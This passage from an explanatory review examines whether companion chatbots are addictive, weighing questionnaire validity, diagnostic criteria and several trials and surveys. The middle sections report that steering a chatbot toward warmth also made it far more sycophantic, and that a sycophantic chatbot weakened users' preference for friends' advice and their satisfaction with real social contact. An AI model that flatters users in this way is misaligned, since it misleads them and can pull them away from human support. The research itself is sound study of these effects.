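where k is the number of statements and r is the average correlation between two of them. The Turkish version scored 0.91, which sounds close to perfect. With 11 statements, an average correlation of only 0.48 is enough to produce it. Alpha also doesn't show what the statements have in common. Eleven statements about loving one's dog could score as well.

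Another check is whether a single underlying trait can account for the pattern of answers. The Turkish version did badly, with a comparative fit index of 0.819, where researchers usually want at least 0.90, and an error index of 0.178, where they usually want less than 0.08. Tiring and İslamoğlu still concluded that the scale is valid, partly because it correlated with a five-item AI dependence scale. But scores on two questionnaires with similar questions can correlate even if neither measures an addiction. Their sample also included few heavy users, since 80% reported using ChatGPT for an hour or less a day.

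Adding up the answers can also give someone a higher total than a person who reports more loss of control and harm. Suppose that seven statements on an 11-item scale concern how much someone thinks about a chatbot and relies on it, four concern loss of control and harm, and each answer scores from 1 to 5. Someone like Denise, who relies on ChatGPT and is content with that, might give the first seven a 5 and the other four a 1, for a total of 39. Someone who gave every statement a 3 would total 33.

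A high score does not prove that a person has lost control, that the chatbot has harmed them, or that they have a disorder. To show that high scores usually indicate a disorder, researchers would have to compare them with the judgments of clinicians who had interviewed the same people. Vasiliu's review finds that the evidence so far lacks clinical correlates.

This makes the published rates hard to interpret. Vasiliu cites a study of Chinese adolescents in which 17% showed AI dependence at first and 24% did a semester later. He also cites a survey of 248 students in Zimbabwe, 33% of whom showed addictive patterns. Both studies concern AI use in general, which for students often means homework. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use, 20 of which sampled college or university students. Some authors treated dependence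 and addiction as synonyms, others considered dependence milder, and in one study problematic use meant plagiarism and cheating.

### Is "addiction" the wrong word?

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) make the most direct case against the idea in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*. They argue that new technologies regularly set off moral panics, and that researchers have repeatedly treated everyday behaviour as a disorder. In their view, calling something an addiction requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and functional impairment, and they found no such evidence for ChatGPT or other chatbots. At least four scales for measuring chatbot addiction already existed, all modelled on substance use disorders, but scales of this kind presuppose the addiction they are meant to detect. They worry that the label will lead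 to needless treatment and excessive regulation of useful tools.

*What Research Says About AI Chatbots and Addiction* (Iyer, 2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 adults that gives some reason to doubt that heavy use is an addiction. The survey found only a weak link between chatbot dependence and depression, and no significant link with well-being. Dependence on the internet or smartphones, by contrast, was strongly associated with depression. If people who score high on a chatbot dependence scale are doing about as well as everyone else, it is unclear whether a high score indicates a disorder.

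Shen and colleagues respond that their Reddit entries provide the missing examples of harm. The Drexel posts contain more examples, including one from a student who skipped classes to use Character.AI and asked how to stop. In the press release, Namvarpour said the pattern was "more than just frequent or enthusiastic use", which is surely true of this student.

Vasiliu also describes the clinical case of a 50-year-old man with a history of depression, but no earlier addictions, who had ChatGPT play five lovers, all based on an idol he admired. He spent about two hours a day with them, and his sleep and work suffered. With his psychiatrist's agreement, he replaced the lovers with two sisterly characters and ruled out love as a theme, and he gradually improved over the next ten days. The harm seems real, even though he spent fewer hours a day than Hana spends on her serial. But he fixed the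 problem in ten days by rewriting the characters, while still talking to them, so he does not look much like someone with a severe addiction. Critics are still right that nobody has shown a distinct disorder, but they can no longer say that nobody has shown impairment in individuals.

A second objection is that a behaviour can be harmful and hard to stop without being an addiction. Kardefelt-Winther and colleagues made this case in *How can we conceptualize behavioural addiction without pathologizing common behaviours?* (2017), before today's chatbots existed. They proposed that an addiction must persist over time and cause significant distress or harm that impairs the person's functioning. They would exclude cases that another disorder explains better, harm that follows from a willing choice, periods of intense involvement without serious impairment, and behaviour that is a way of coping.

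The exclusion for coping would rule out a diagnosis for many companion users. The Drexel team found that coping was the most common reason for using Character.AI, appearing in 39 posts, and another 24 mentioned loneliness or isolation. In 18 posts, teenagers said they used it less once they had new friends, a partner or other things to do. One wrote that spending more time with friends had taken away the urge. These teenagers' chatbot use looks more like a response to another problem, which treatment for chatbot addiction might miss.

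But people who drink to cope can also become unable to stop drinking. DSM-5 even lists gaming to escape as a symptom, whereas Kardefelt-Winther and colleagues' exclusion would count it against a diagnosis. Shen and colleagues add that leaving real problems undiagnosed also does harm. The exclusion is useful for deciding what to treat first, but less useful for deciding whether use is compulsive, because Piotr would be acting against his own wish whether or not he was coping with something.

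In *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire* (2021), Satchell and colleagues tested well-known social media addiction scales by parodying them. They reworded statements from the scales to be about spending time with friends, gave the questionnaire to 807 people, and scored it by the methods that social media researchers use. The questionnaire passed the usual statistical checks, and 69% of the sample were classified as addicted to their friends.

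This objection applies to companions even more than to social media, because companions imitate friends. People think about their friends when they are apart (salience, in Griffiths' terms), feel better after talking to them (mood modification), and miss them (withdrawal). A scale that relies on these components will classify a person with a satisfying companion as partly addicted just because the companion works as intended. *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (2026) raises a related doubt about the questionnaires that Satchell and colleagues parodied, which reduce criteria from substance disorders to a single score.

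The joke does not discredit every item, however. Few people delete their friends' phone numbers to stop themselves calling, then add them back the same evening. Items about failed attempts to stop and about harm the person can name distinguish addiction from friendship much better than items about affection.

### The criteria one by one

Salience, or preoccupation, was the most common symptom in Shen and colleagues' entries but not in the other two studies, and much of the evidence for it is weak. The Drexel team's most frequent code for it was attachment to the bots, but Walter, with his ten minutes of use each morning, would show that too. Another 30 posts are stronger evidence because they describe persistent thoughts about the app and strong urges to return to it. ICD-11 is stricter, requiring that the activity take priority over the rest of life. Forty posts describe putting Character.AI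 before everything else, and 16 describe giving up hobbies. One teenager had stopped drawing and writing fan fiction. These changes are specific enough for a parent or teacher to confirm, but no one did so.

People clearly use companions to change their mood. Many companions are made for this, which is probably why few posters in the two smaller studies mentioned it. *Frictionless Love* used a model to check every exchange for it, and it was the most common sign. But it is very weak evidence of addiction, since people also use music and hot baths to change their mood.

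Tolerance has the least support. Shen and colleagues say they did not observe it in the traditional sense of needing more and more time for the same effect, and they left it out of their count of symptoms. They did notice people opening more chats at once and using chatbots for a wider range of purposes. They suggest this broadening may be a form of tolerance, citing research on gamers, who rarely described tolerance as a need for more time. The suggestion is reasonable, but it makes the criterion very easy to meet, because people who find a tool useful tend to find more uses for it.

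The Drexel team counted signs of tolerance, but found only five posts about increasing use. One gave a screen time of 89 hours in a week, almost 13 hours a day. That is alarming, but it doesn't show that the person needed more than before to get the same satisfaction. *Frictionless Love* replaced tolerance with "attachment to chatbot". The example it gave the model, of someone who grew attached to a character and talked to him every day, would also fit the start of most relationships.

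The evidence on withdrawal is mixed with complaints about the product. The most common Drexel code for withdrawal covers anger or sadness about updates and restrictions (22 posts), while only five posts describe thinking about Character.AI after quitting. Customers get angry when a company makes a product they like worse, and *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* notes that distress after the sudden loss of a digital support may be an expected response. A better sign of withdrawal is distress while trying to stay away from a service that is still available. Some posts describe this, including one from a teenager who felt they would "go crazy" without the app.

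Deception appears only in the DSM-5 list. Eighteen Drexel posts express shame, and some of the writers hid how much they used the app. But people also hide habits for fear of being laughed at, and one teenager gave that reason.

The evidence is strongest for loss of control. Both teams found people who had quit and come back, often by deleting and reinstalling the app. In 60 Drexel posts, users express frustration with their own use, often with being unable to stop, and in 36 they ask for advice on quitting. In Shen and colleagues' sample, users rated attempts to cut down or stop in 28 entries, and in 15 of those they said it had not helped. Attachment alone does not explain this behaviour, which is also hard to mistake for enthusiasm. The accounts come from people who went online to say that they had a problem, so they show that loss of control happens but not how often.

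Users also give first-hand accounts of conflict and functional impairment, including missed classes, falling grades, lost sleep and neglected friends. Their forum posts cannot show whether chatbot use caused these problems or whether depression did. One teenager wrote that occasional use had become daily "once I started to sink into depression". Depression can ruin sleep and schoolwork without a chatbot, and it can also make someone talk to a chatbot all night.

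Researchers have neglected duration more than any other criterion. The criteria in both manuals describe a pattern over about 12 months, but none of the three Reddit studies followed anyone over time. Readers often can't tell whether a post describes a bad fortnight in the school holidays or a problem that has lasted two years. Even Piotr's two deletions, which look like a clear sign of relapse, could have happened in the same week.

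## Do companion-like chatbots make people want more of what they enjoy less?

People who talked every weekday to a warm, companion-like chatbot enjoyed it slightly less as the weeks went by, but they were sadder to part from it than people who had talked to a colder one. Kirk and colleagues found this in a trial with the 2,028 UK adults they had first surveyed about AI companionship. Robinson and Berridge had separated liking from wanting in their work on drugs, and Kirk and colleagues wanted to know whether the two also diverge in people who use such a chatbot. Reddit posts and one-off questionnaires can't show this. In a randomised trial, researchers assign the chatbots at random, so the groups start out alike and later differences between them are probably due to the chatbots.

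### How to make one chatbot warmer or colder

Kirk and colleagues needed versions of one chatbot that differed in relationship-seeking behaviour, or acting like a person who wants a bond. They define this to include humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of investment in the user.

If the researchers had used written instructions to make the chatbot warm or formal, participants could have unintentionally overridden them by asking it to talk like a close friend or act more like a tool. When the researchers simulated these requests, the scores of chatbots given such instructions moved by about four points on a ten-point scale.

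The researchers used a steering vector instead. A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers, which recalculate the list before the model chooses the next word. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the model's own numbers at one layer. If h stands for the model's numbers at that layer and v for the steering vector, the model carries on from

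h + λv

instead of from h. The researchers choose λ. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. At λ = 1 they add one full copy of the vector, and the chatbot becomes warm and sociable. At λ = −1 they subtract a copy, and it becomes formal and distant.

To find v, the researchers had language models write thousands of test cases, each with one reply that sought a relationship and one that avoided it. They adjusted v until adding it made the first reply more likely and the second less likely, and subtracting it did the reverse. They applied the finished vector to layer 31 of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model made by Meta. With the vector applied, simulated requests to change style moved the chatbot by less than a quarter of a point, even at stronger settings than the trial used. In a separate study, 297 people found the chatbot steadily warmer as λ rose, with little loss of coherence.

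The vector also changed how much the chatbot agreed with people. Scores on tests of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users whether or not they are right, rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. The trial used only λ values between −1 and 1, but people with a warmer chatbot probably also had a more agreeable one, and the results can't show which quality affected them.

### Four weeks with five versions

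The trial used five versions of the chatbot, with λ set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. About 400 people talked to each version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomized whether each person discussed emotional topics or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. After each session, people rated from 0 to 100 how likeable, engaging and helpful the chatbot was. On Fridays they also answered questions about attachment. The main comparison is between the two warm versions, with λ above zero, and the two cold ones, with λ below zero.

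After the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Part of the change came from people enjoying the warm versions less, as their ratings of them fell by 0.17 points a session, or about 3 points over the month. The rest came from the cold versions, whose ratings rose by 0.19 points a session, or nearly 4 points. People did not find the warm versions more helpful than the cold ones. Memory made no difference to any of these ratings, although people noticed when a chatbot had it.

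Kirk and colleagues' main measure of wanting was how much people agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." They call this separation distress, and it was 6.0 points higher with the warm versions. At the end of the month, people who had used the warm versions also rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future, after adjusting for their answers at the start. They also felt 10.3 points more understood, but this feeling weakened over the month in every group, and faster with the warm versions.

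Warmth had no measurable effect on participants' psychosocial health. The researchers combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social ties and general well-being into two scores. The warm and cold groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health and 0.04 in social health, and neither difference was statistically significant. People felt 2.5 points better right after talking to a warm chatbot, but this benefit also faded. Those who spent the month on emotional subjects ended it with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations, than those who debated policy.

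Enjoyment, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower at the warmer setting, λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. They also point out that in addiction, by contrast, larger doses usually produce more dependence.

Ordinary chatbots may already be close to that peak. The researchers gave 100 prompts to each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had the language model GPT-4.1 score the replies from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The median model released in 2025 scored about the same as the steered Llama would at λ = 0.28, which falls between two of the trial's five settings, 0 and 0.5, and is slightly closer to 0.5. The trend depends on one model's scoring of single replies to the researchers' own test prompts, so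 it is weak evidence of how the same models behave over weeks of conversation. It also does not cover models released since.

### One conversation or twenty

To see what repeated use adds, Kirk and colleagues ran a second trial in which 1,506 other people had a single session with one of the same five versions. About a month later, those who had used a warm version wanted future AI companionship no more than the rest did (the difference was 1.3 points, which could easily be chance). The warm versions had increased this desire in the month-long trial, so it may take repeated contact to develop.

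But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two trials, so the groups may have differed in ways nobody measured, even though both came from the same pool of volunteers. People in the long trial answered the question right after their last session, while people in the short one answered it a month after theirs. If the researchers had waited a month to ask people in the long trial, the effect might have worn off there too.

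The same caution applies to a test of what people did rather than what they said. After the last session of the long trial and the only session of the short one, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them say goodbye to their chatbot for no extra pay. In the long trial 44% did so, and the odds were twice as high as after a single session. But people with warm versions were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than people with cold ones, partly because many users of the coldest version also said goodbye. Some of them may have done so out of politeness after a month of daily conversations.

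### The 23% who wanted it more and liked it less

Averages can hide a minority of people who come to want the chatbot more and like it less, the pattern that would suggest addiction. Kirk and colleagues therefore estimated two trends for each person, one from the daily ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was, and one from the weekly answers about sadness. They then sorted people into four profiles by whether each trend went up or down.

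| Profile | Liking | Wanting | Share of people | Share expected if the trends were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned engagement | Up | Up | 45.2% | 40.2% |
| Aligned disengagement | Down | Down | 18.1% | 13.1% |
| Satiation | Up | Down | 13.8% | 18.8% |
| Dependency | Down | Up | 23.0% | 28.0% |

The last column can be calculated from the one before it. Wanting rose in 68.2% of people and liking fell in 41.1%. If the two changes were independent, both would occur in 0.682 × 0.411 = 28.0% of people. Liking and wanting moved together in most people, and the dependency profile occurred in 23.0%, less often than chance would predict.

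The profiles also don't reflect how steep the trends were. Someone whose liking fell from 71 to 70 while their sadness rose from 20 to 22 has the same profile as someone whose liking fell sharply while their sadness rose sharply.

Most of the increase in sadness came in the fourth week, when people were about to lose the chatbot for good. In the first three weeks, the statement about conversations being finished referred to a weekend break. Almost anyone would be sadder about a permanent parting than about a weekend apart, even if they didn't want the chatbot any more than before.

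Kirk and colleagues also tested whether warm chatbots made the dependency profile more common, and expressed the answer as a number needed to harm. In medicine, this is how many people have to receive a treatment for one more of them to suffer a particular side effect:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with the exposure − risk without it)

For every 23 people who used a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more had the dependency profile, a difference of 4.3 percentage points. Combined with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that about 25% of people with a warm chatbot had the profile, against about 21% with a cold one. The researchers also compared people who discussed emotional topics with a warm chatbot and people who discussed policy with a cold one. There, the difference was one more person in every 11, which implies about 27% against 18%.

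The figure of 11 is a better guide to companion apps, because their users tend to get warmth and personal conversation together. It is also better supported (p = 0.002). The figure of 23 has a p-value of 0.025, but this comes from a one-sided test, which can detect only an increase. A two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.05, the usual threshold for significance.

How much both numbers mean depends on how well the profile identifies dependency. Nearly one in five people who debated UK policy with a deliberately cold chatbot were classed as "forming a dependency", so the profile is probably picking up a good deal besides dependency. "Harm" is the formula's term, and here it means only that a person had the profile. Warm chatbots did not lower psychosocial health on average.

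### Do sadness and a wish for more amount to compulsion?

Even if all these effects are real, they do not show that warm chatbots cause compulsive use. Kirk and colleagues paid people to turn up and set the length of the conversations, so nobody could stay up late talking to the chatbot. The researchers also do not describe measuring whether anyone wished to use it less.

Sadness when a conversation ends is a poor measure of whether people want more of what they enjoy less. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, treats this sadness as one of four ordinary signs of attachment and argues that attachment to a companion can be good for people. Walter, who talks to his Replika for ten minutes each morning, would probably agree that he is sad when the conversations end. Piotr, who has twice deleted his app, might be relieved if the company shut it down.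 A survey that used this sadness to measure wanting would give Walter the higher score, although only Piotr has lost control.

It also doesn't measure the cue-driven pull that Robinson and Berridge call "wanting". Another of Kirk and colleagues' statements came closer. It was about wishing to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions, but the researchers combined it with a statement about using the chatbot's advice or information. Warm versions raised the combined score by only 2.7 points, compared with 8.6 for emotional topics.

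The wish for future companionship is ambiguous in another way. Someone who talks to a chatbot for a month, likes it and plans to continue may be making a reasonable choice, which would be evidence of endorsed use. The same plan would be worrying in someone who thought they would be better off without it. Kirk and colleagues found that people who were sadder at parting were also more likely to want AI companionship later, and suggest that using a chatbot may make people want to use it more. But the finding is a correlation, and people who take easily to chatbots might well report both the sadness and the wish for more.

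These results are more informative about how companies choose between chatbots. Developers often train models on ratings that people give after a single conversation, when a warm chatbot's advantage is greatest. If that advantage shrinks from 11 points to 4 within a month, the ratings overstate how much people will go on enjoying the warm chatbot.

### Who carries on when the trial ends?

One way to look for a habit is to stop paying people and see whether they continue. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants sent in time-stamped screenshots as proof, and 155 finished.

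The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. The Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support after one week (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and after two weeks, but the difference had disappeared by day 21.

Within the Replika group, people who wanted company at the start were more likely to see the chatbot as humanlike, and those who did reported larger and more positive effects on their relationships. Their scores on the separate social health questionnaire were no different. This part of the study is correlational because the researchers could not assign people to see the chatbot as humanlike.

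Four weeks after the trial, Guingrich and Graziano asked participants whether they had kept playing the word games or using Replika. In each group, 65 people replied. Forty of the word-game players (62%) had continued after the trial, compared with 14 of the Replika users (22%). When surveyed, 26 people were still playing and six were still using Replika. The researchers had predicted that the chatbot would be no more habit-forming than the games, and it was less habit-forming.

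This is good evidence that companions don't hook most people who try them, but much weaker evidence about people like Piotr. People may keep using something because they like it as well as out of habit, and many people who do a daily Wordle are surely happy to. The group was also small. Even if none of the 65 Replika users had become compulsive, the true rate among similar people could be as high as 4.5% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). People whom researchers pay to try Replika may also be less drawn to it than people who seek it out.

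Guingrich and Graziano also describe a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues, who encouraged 89 people to use a chatbot for social and emotional conversations. The participants became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it. This is another reason not to treat attachment as an early sign of addiction.

### Does longer use cause dependence?

The best-known evidence that companion-like chatbots might have this effect comes from a trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice. They measured loneliness, socialising with real people,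 emotional dependence and problematic use.

Neither the type of voice nor the topic had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. In the first version of the paper, the team wrote that people were less lonely after the study, especially with the engaging voice, but the revised abstract reports no such effect. An average fall in loneliness would have been hard to interpret anyway because, as De Freitas notes, the trial had no comparison group that went without AI.

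The team found that people who chose to use ChatGPT for longer had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. Guingrich and Graziano describe these associations as small, with coefficients no larger than 0.06. Higher trust in the chatbot and greater attraction to it were also associated with more dependence and problematic use.

These correlations come from a randomised trial, but the randomisation doesn't make them causal, because Fang and colleagues set only a minimum amount of use and let people decide how much more to use the chatbot. Someone whose closest friend moves away in the second week may talk to ChatGPT more and also end the month lonelier. The researchers adjusted for people's scores at the start, but that can't account for later events. To find out whether longer use causes dependence, they would have had to randomly assign different amounts of use. They would also have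 needed heavier users, since the average was only about five minutes a day.

*Always Want to Use it for Everything* found that the dependence measures it tested did not match young adults' own reports of being dependent, which is a reason to doubt dependence questionnaires here too.

Fang and colleagues varied warmth differently from Kirk and colleagues, so their result does not contradict the effect of warmth in Kirk's British trial. The two trials are harder to reconcile on topics. Emotional conversations clearly increased reliance in Kirk's trial, but personal conversations did not significantly affect dependence in Fang's. One reason may be that Fang's trial had about 330 people for each type of topic, while Kirk's had nearly 1,000. Another is that wanting to discuss a problem with a chatbot is much milder than depending on one.

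### Coming to prefer the chatbot

The same 981 people did change in whether they preferred to talk to a human or an AI about personal matters. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, found that this preference shifted from humans towards AI over the four weeks, but only when the conversations turned personal. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) reports that among people assigned to personal topics, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those free to choose their topics, preference for humans fell by 5.4% and preference for AI rose by 9.5%.

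A few minutes a day was therefore enough to change whom people wanted to confide in, even though talking about personal topics had no significant effect on their dependence scores. This looks like a change in what people would choose rather than a loss of control, and asking them whether they endorse their use would not detect it.

Shi and colleagues also ran two shorter experiments. They asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Only people who had preferred an AI rated its support as better than human support. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, including those who had preferred a human.

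People who expected little from the AI may have found it better than they had feared. That is a more likely explanation for this result than wanting without liking, which it resembles at first sight. Similarly, someone who decides that a restaurant is decent rather than terrible can become more willing to go back without preferring it to home cooking.

Nobody appears to have repeated Kirk and colleagues' trial with the same method. The closest study is Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), which randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. The two studies are more comparable than they may seem, because the steering vector that made Kirk and colleagues' chatbots warmer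 also made them more sycophantic.

The two trials had similar results for wanting, but their results for liking differed more. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, most people still preferred to ask friends and family for advice rather than a chatbot, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. People in that trial felt more understood, especially by the sycophantic chatbot, but their mood after conversations stayed level or declined slightly. In the British trial, people felt less understood as the weeks passed.

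So the Americans turned more readily to a chatbot that they valued more in at least one way, which doesn't fit the pattern of addiction. In a statistical analysis, feeling understood accounted for 59% of the shift in whom they would ask for advice. The trials' results may differ because Kirk and colleagues' measure of understanding also covered feeling connected to the chatbot. The schedules may also matter, since people who talk to a chatbot every other day may tire of it more slowly than people who talk to it every weekday.

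Ibrahim and colleagues found that people who used a sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who used a neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The sycophantic chatbot's users spent as much time with other people as before, but felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives.

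## What happens after long use, and when people stop?

People who used Character.AI intensively tended to still be using it a year later, and those who used it most by then had slightly lower well-being, though this is a correlation. In a separate trial, people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became slightly less lonely, but most people in the trial used ChatGPT for work. Some users have been distraught when companies changed or withdrew a companion, but their distress doesn't show that they had used it compulsively.

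### A year on Character.AI

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and invited them back about a year later. Only 439 took part again, and 108 of them had stopped. The researchers write in one place that these people had stopped using Character.AI and in another that they had stopped using chatbots, so some may have moved to a different app.

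The odds that people continued using Character.AI nearly doubled with each standard deviation increase in how intensively they used it at the start, a measure that combines time spent and how far chatbots had become part of a person's routine and feelings. People who came mainly for companionship were no more likely to continue than people who came for something else, which is some evidence against the idea that companionship makes the app hard to leave. But Zhang and colleagues don't report whether the 108 people who stopped found it hard, or whether any of the 331 who continued had tried to stop. They would count both Piotr, who keeps reinstalling his app, and Hana, who enjoys her serial, as continuing users.

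The researchers propose a chain of events that would connect companion use to lower well-being. Heavy use at one time leads to heavy use later, this takes time away from other people, and having less human contact makes users less happy. They estimated how strongly each step was associated with the next, in standard deviations:

- Intensity at the start and intensity a year later: 0.42
- Intensity a year later and time spent with people in person: −0.17
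- Time spent with people in person and well-being: 0.14

Multiplying the last two figures gives the part of the association between use and well-being that runs through human contact:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02.

This effect is very small. A further −0.06 of the association was not explained by human contact, so by Zhang and colleagues' own figures, human contact accounts for less than a third of the total. They still conclude that lower human contact is the main explanation, presumably because the −0.06 was not statistically significant.

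The surveys also can't show that chatbots replaced people. Zhang and colleagues asked about in-person time only in the second survey, so they don't know whether it had fallen. Some users may have been isolated before they started using chatbots. The researchers also simulated levels of chatbot use between the two surveys, and the association stayed negative. But they made those values by blending the two real measurements, so they add no information about which came first.

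About 700 of the 743 people who did not return had left Prolific, where the researchers had recruited them, so few had simply ignored the invitation. This makes the 37% return rate somewhat less worrying. But the people who returned tended to have been less happy at the start, and to have used Character.AI less intensively, than those who did not, which can create a false association between heavy use and unhappiness. If unhappy people and light users are the most likely to return, the heavy users who return will include an unusual number of unhappy people, even if heavy use and unhappiness were unrelated in the original group.

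Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for this by estimating each person's chance of returning and adjusting the results accordingly. The estimate can't account for anything they didn't measure, so the correction may be incomplete. Even a small remaining distortion could matter because the effect they found is small. The lost participants also make the published averages misleading. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but the first average includes the people who left, who tended to be happier.

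### Does loneliness come first?

Zhang and colleagues did not test whether low well-being at the start predicted heavier use a year later. The nearest evidence is about loneliness. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia for a year, surveying them four times.

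Folk and Dunn's results depended on how they measured loneliness. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots later became lonelier. On a broader, more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn says that loneliness seems to lead people to AI, which can in turn make them lonelier. The first claim is better supported because it comes from the broader, more stable measure. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and advise against drawing strong conclusions.

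Other research also suggests that many users were lonely before they started. De Freitas describes a survey in which 90% of students using a chatbot were lonely, compared with 53% in similar student groups. This survey was also done at a single point in time, but a chatbot seems unlikely to have caused so large a difference by itself.

If loneliness and chatbot use reinforce each other, people could end up using a companion far more than they would have chosen at the start, even if each conversation was a reasonable choice. That would be compulsive use only if they also wished to use it less. Either way, it would be a reason to ask them whether they approve of the overall pattern, as well as whether they wanted each conversation.

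### Using AI to manage feelings

What people use AI for may matter more than how often they use it. The evidence comes from two studies of the same people. The first was the 2024 five-week experiment mentioned earlier.

In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) asked 89 people to have social and emotional conversations with ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi for at least ten minutes a day. Another 60 people used AI as they normally would. Attachment rose by 61% in the first group and 28% in the second, while dependence rose by about 9% in the first and 10% in the second. By the end, about 15% of each group reported at least one symptom of dependence.

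Withdrawal symptoms rose by 18% among the people who had emotional conversations and by 16% in the comparison group. Without that comparison, the 18% rise could have been mistaken for an effect of the emotional conversations. But the study was too small to rule out a modest effect. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in dependence runs from about 12 percentage points lower to 10 points higher.

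A year later, Suh, Hadley and Saha surveyed 114 of the same people for *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*. By then, which group someone had been in made no detectable difference. At the end of the experiment, people had also rated how strongly they were motivated by escape, company, entertainment and practical help. Those who had rated any of these motives more strongly scored higher on problematic use in the later survey.

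Suh and her colleagues then tested whether frequency of use or emotional use explained the connection between the earlier motives and the later problems. They measured emotional use by agreement that one uses AI "to manage my feelings" and "to overcome certain difficulties". In separate analyses, emotional use accounted for 60% of the connection and frequency for 18%. Emotional use remained the stronger of the two when the researchers analysed them together, even among people whose original motives were practical.

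Several features of the study probably exaggerate this difference. The researchers measured emotional use and problematic use in the same survey, so they can't tell which came first. The questionnaire on problematic use also includes questions about turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety, so someone who uses AI to manage their feelings will score higher on both measures. The measure of frequency was crude, because its top category, "multiple times per day", would include both five short questions and five hours of conversation.

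The score also leaves out the two statements most relevant to stopping, which concern failed attempts to cut down and distress when ChatGPT is unavailable. Suh and her colleagues dropped them because another questionnaire in the survey covered similar topics. Few participants had serious problems, with only seven of the 114 scoring above the midpoint of the scale. The study is reasonable evidence that emotional use goes with somewhat more problems among people who mostly have few, but it is much weaker evidence about who loses control.

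### Dependent and content

Some people who score high on problematic use seem to be doing well. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2024), in *Chatbot Companionship*, surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and sorted them statistically into seven groups. Members of one group, the "Fulfilled Dependent Users" (18% of the sample), had long sessions and strong feelings for their chatbots, but they were less lonely than average and said that chatbots had improved their dealings with other people.

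Another group, the "Lonely Moderate Users", scored similarly on problematic use but were very lonely, socialised little and preferred chatbots to people. Denise might belong to the fulfilled group if she also has good friends.

The seven groups overlap heavily and are less distinct than their names suggest. A common test, the silhouette score, compares how close people are to others in their own group and to those in the nearest other group. The groups scored −0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1, where higher scores mean more distinct groups. Liu and her colleagues also sorted people partly by psychological and social traits, so some of the contrast between lonely and fulfilled users comes from the sorting itself.

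In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) found similarly mixed results among 467 people who used AI for social purposes. People with closer bonds felt much more cared for in the relationship, but closeness was only weakly associated with loneliness in general. Participants' companions were about 19 months old on average, but the ages varied so much that a few very old ones probably raised the average.

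Both surveys are evidence that people can be content with a companion they use a lot, but not that the benefit lasts. Fewer than 8% of Liu and her colleagues' participants had used their chatbots for more than about a year, and neither team followed anyone over time. Disappointed users also tend to leave, and a survey of current users misses them, so it is not surprising that the long-standing users who remain are satisfied.

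### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of stopping. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. They randomly assigned 306 to stop for 14 days and the other 319 to stop for one day. Asking everyone to stop for at least a day made people's expectations less likely to affect the results.

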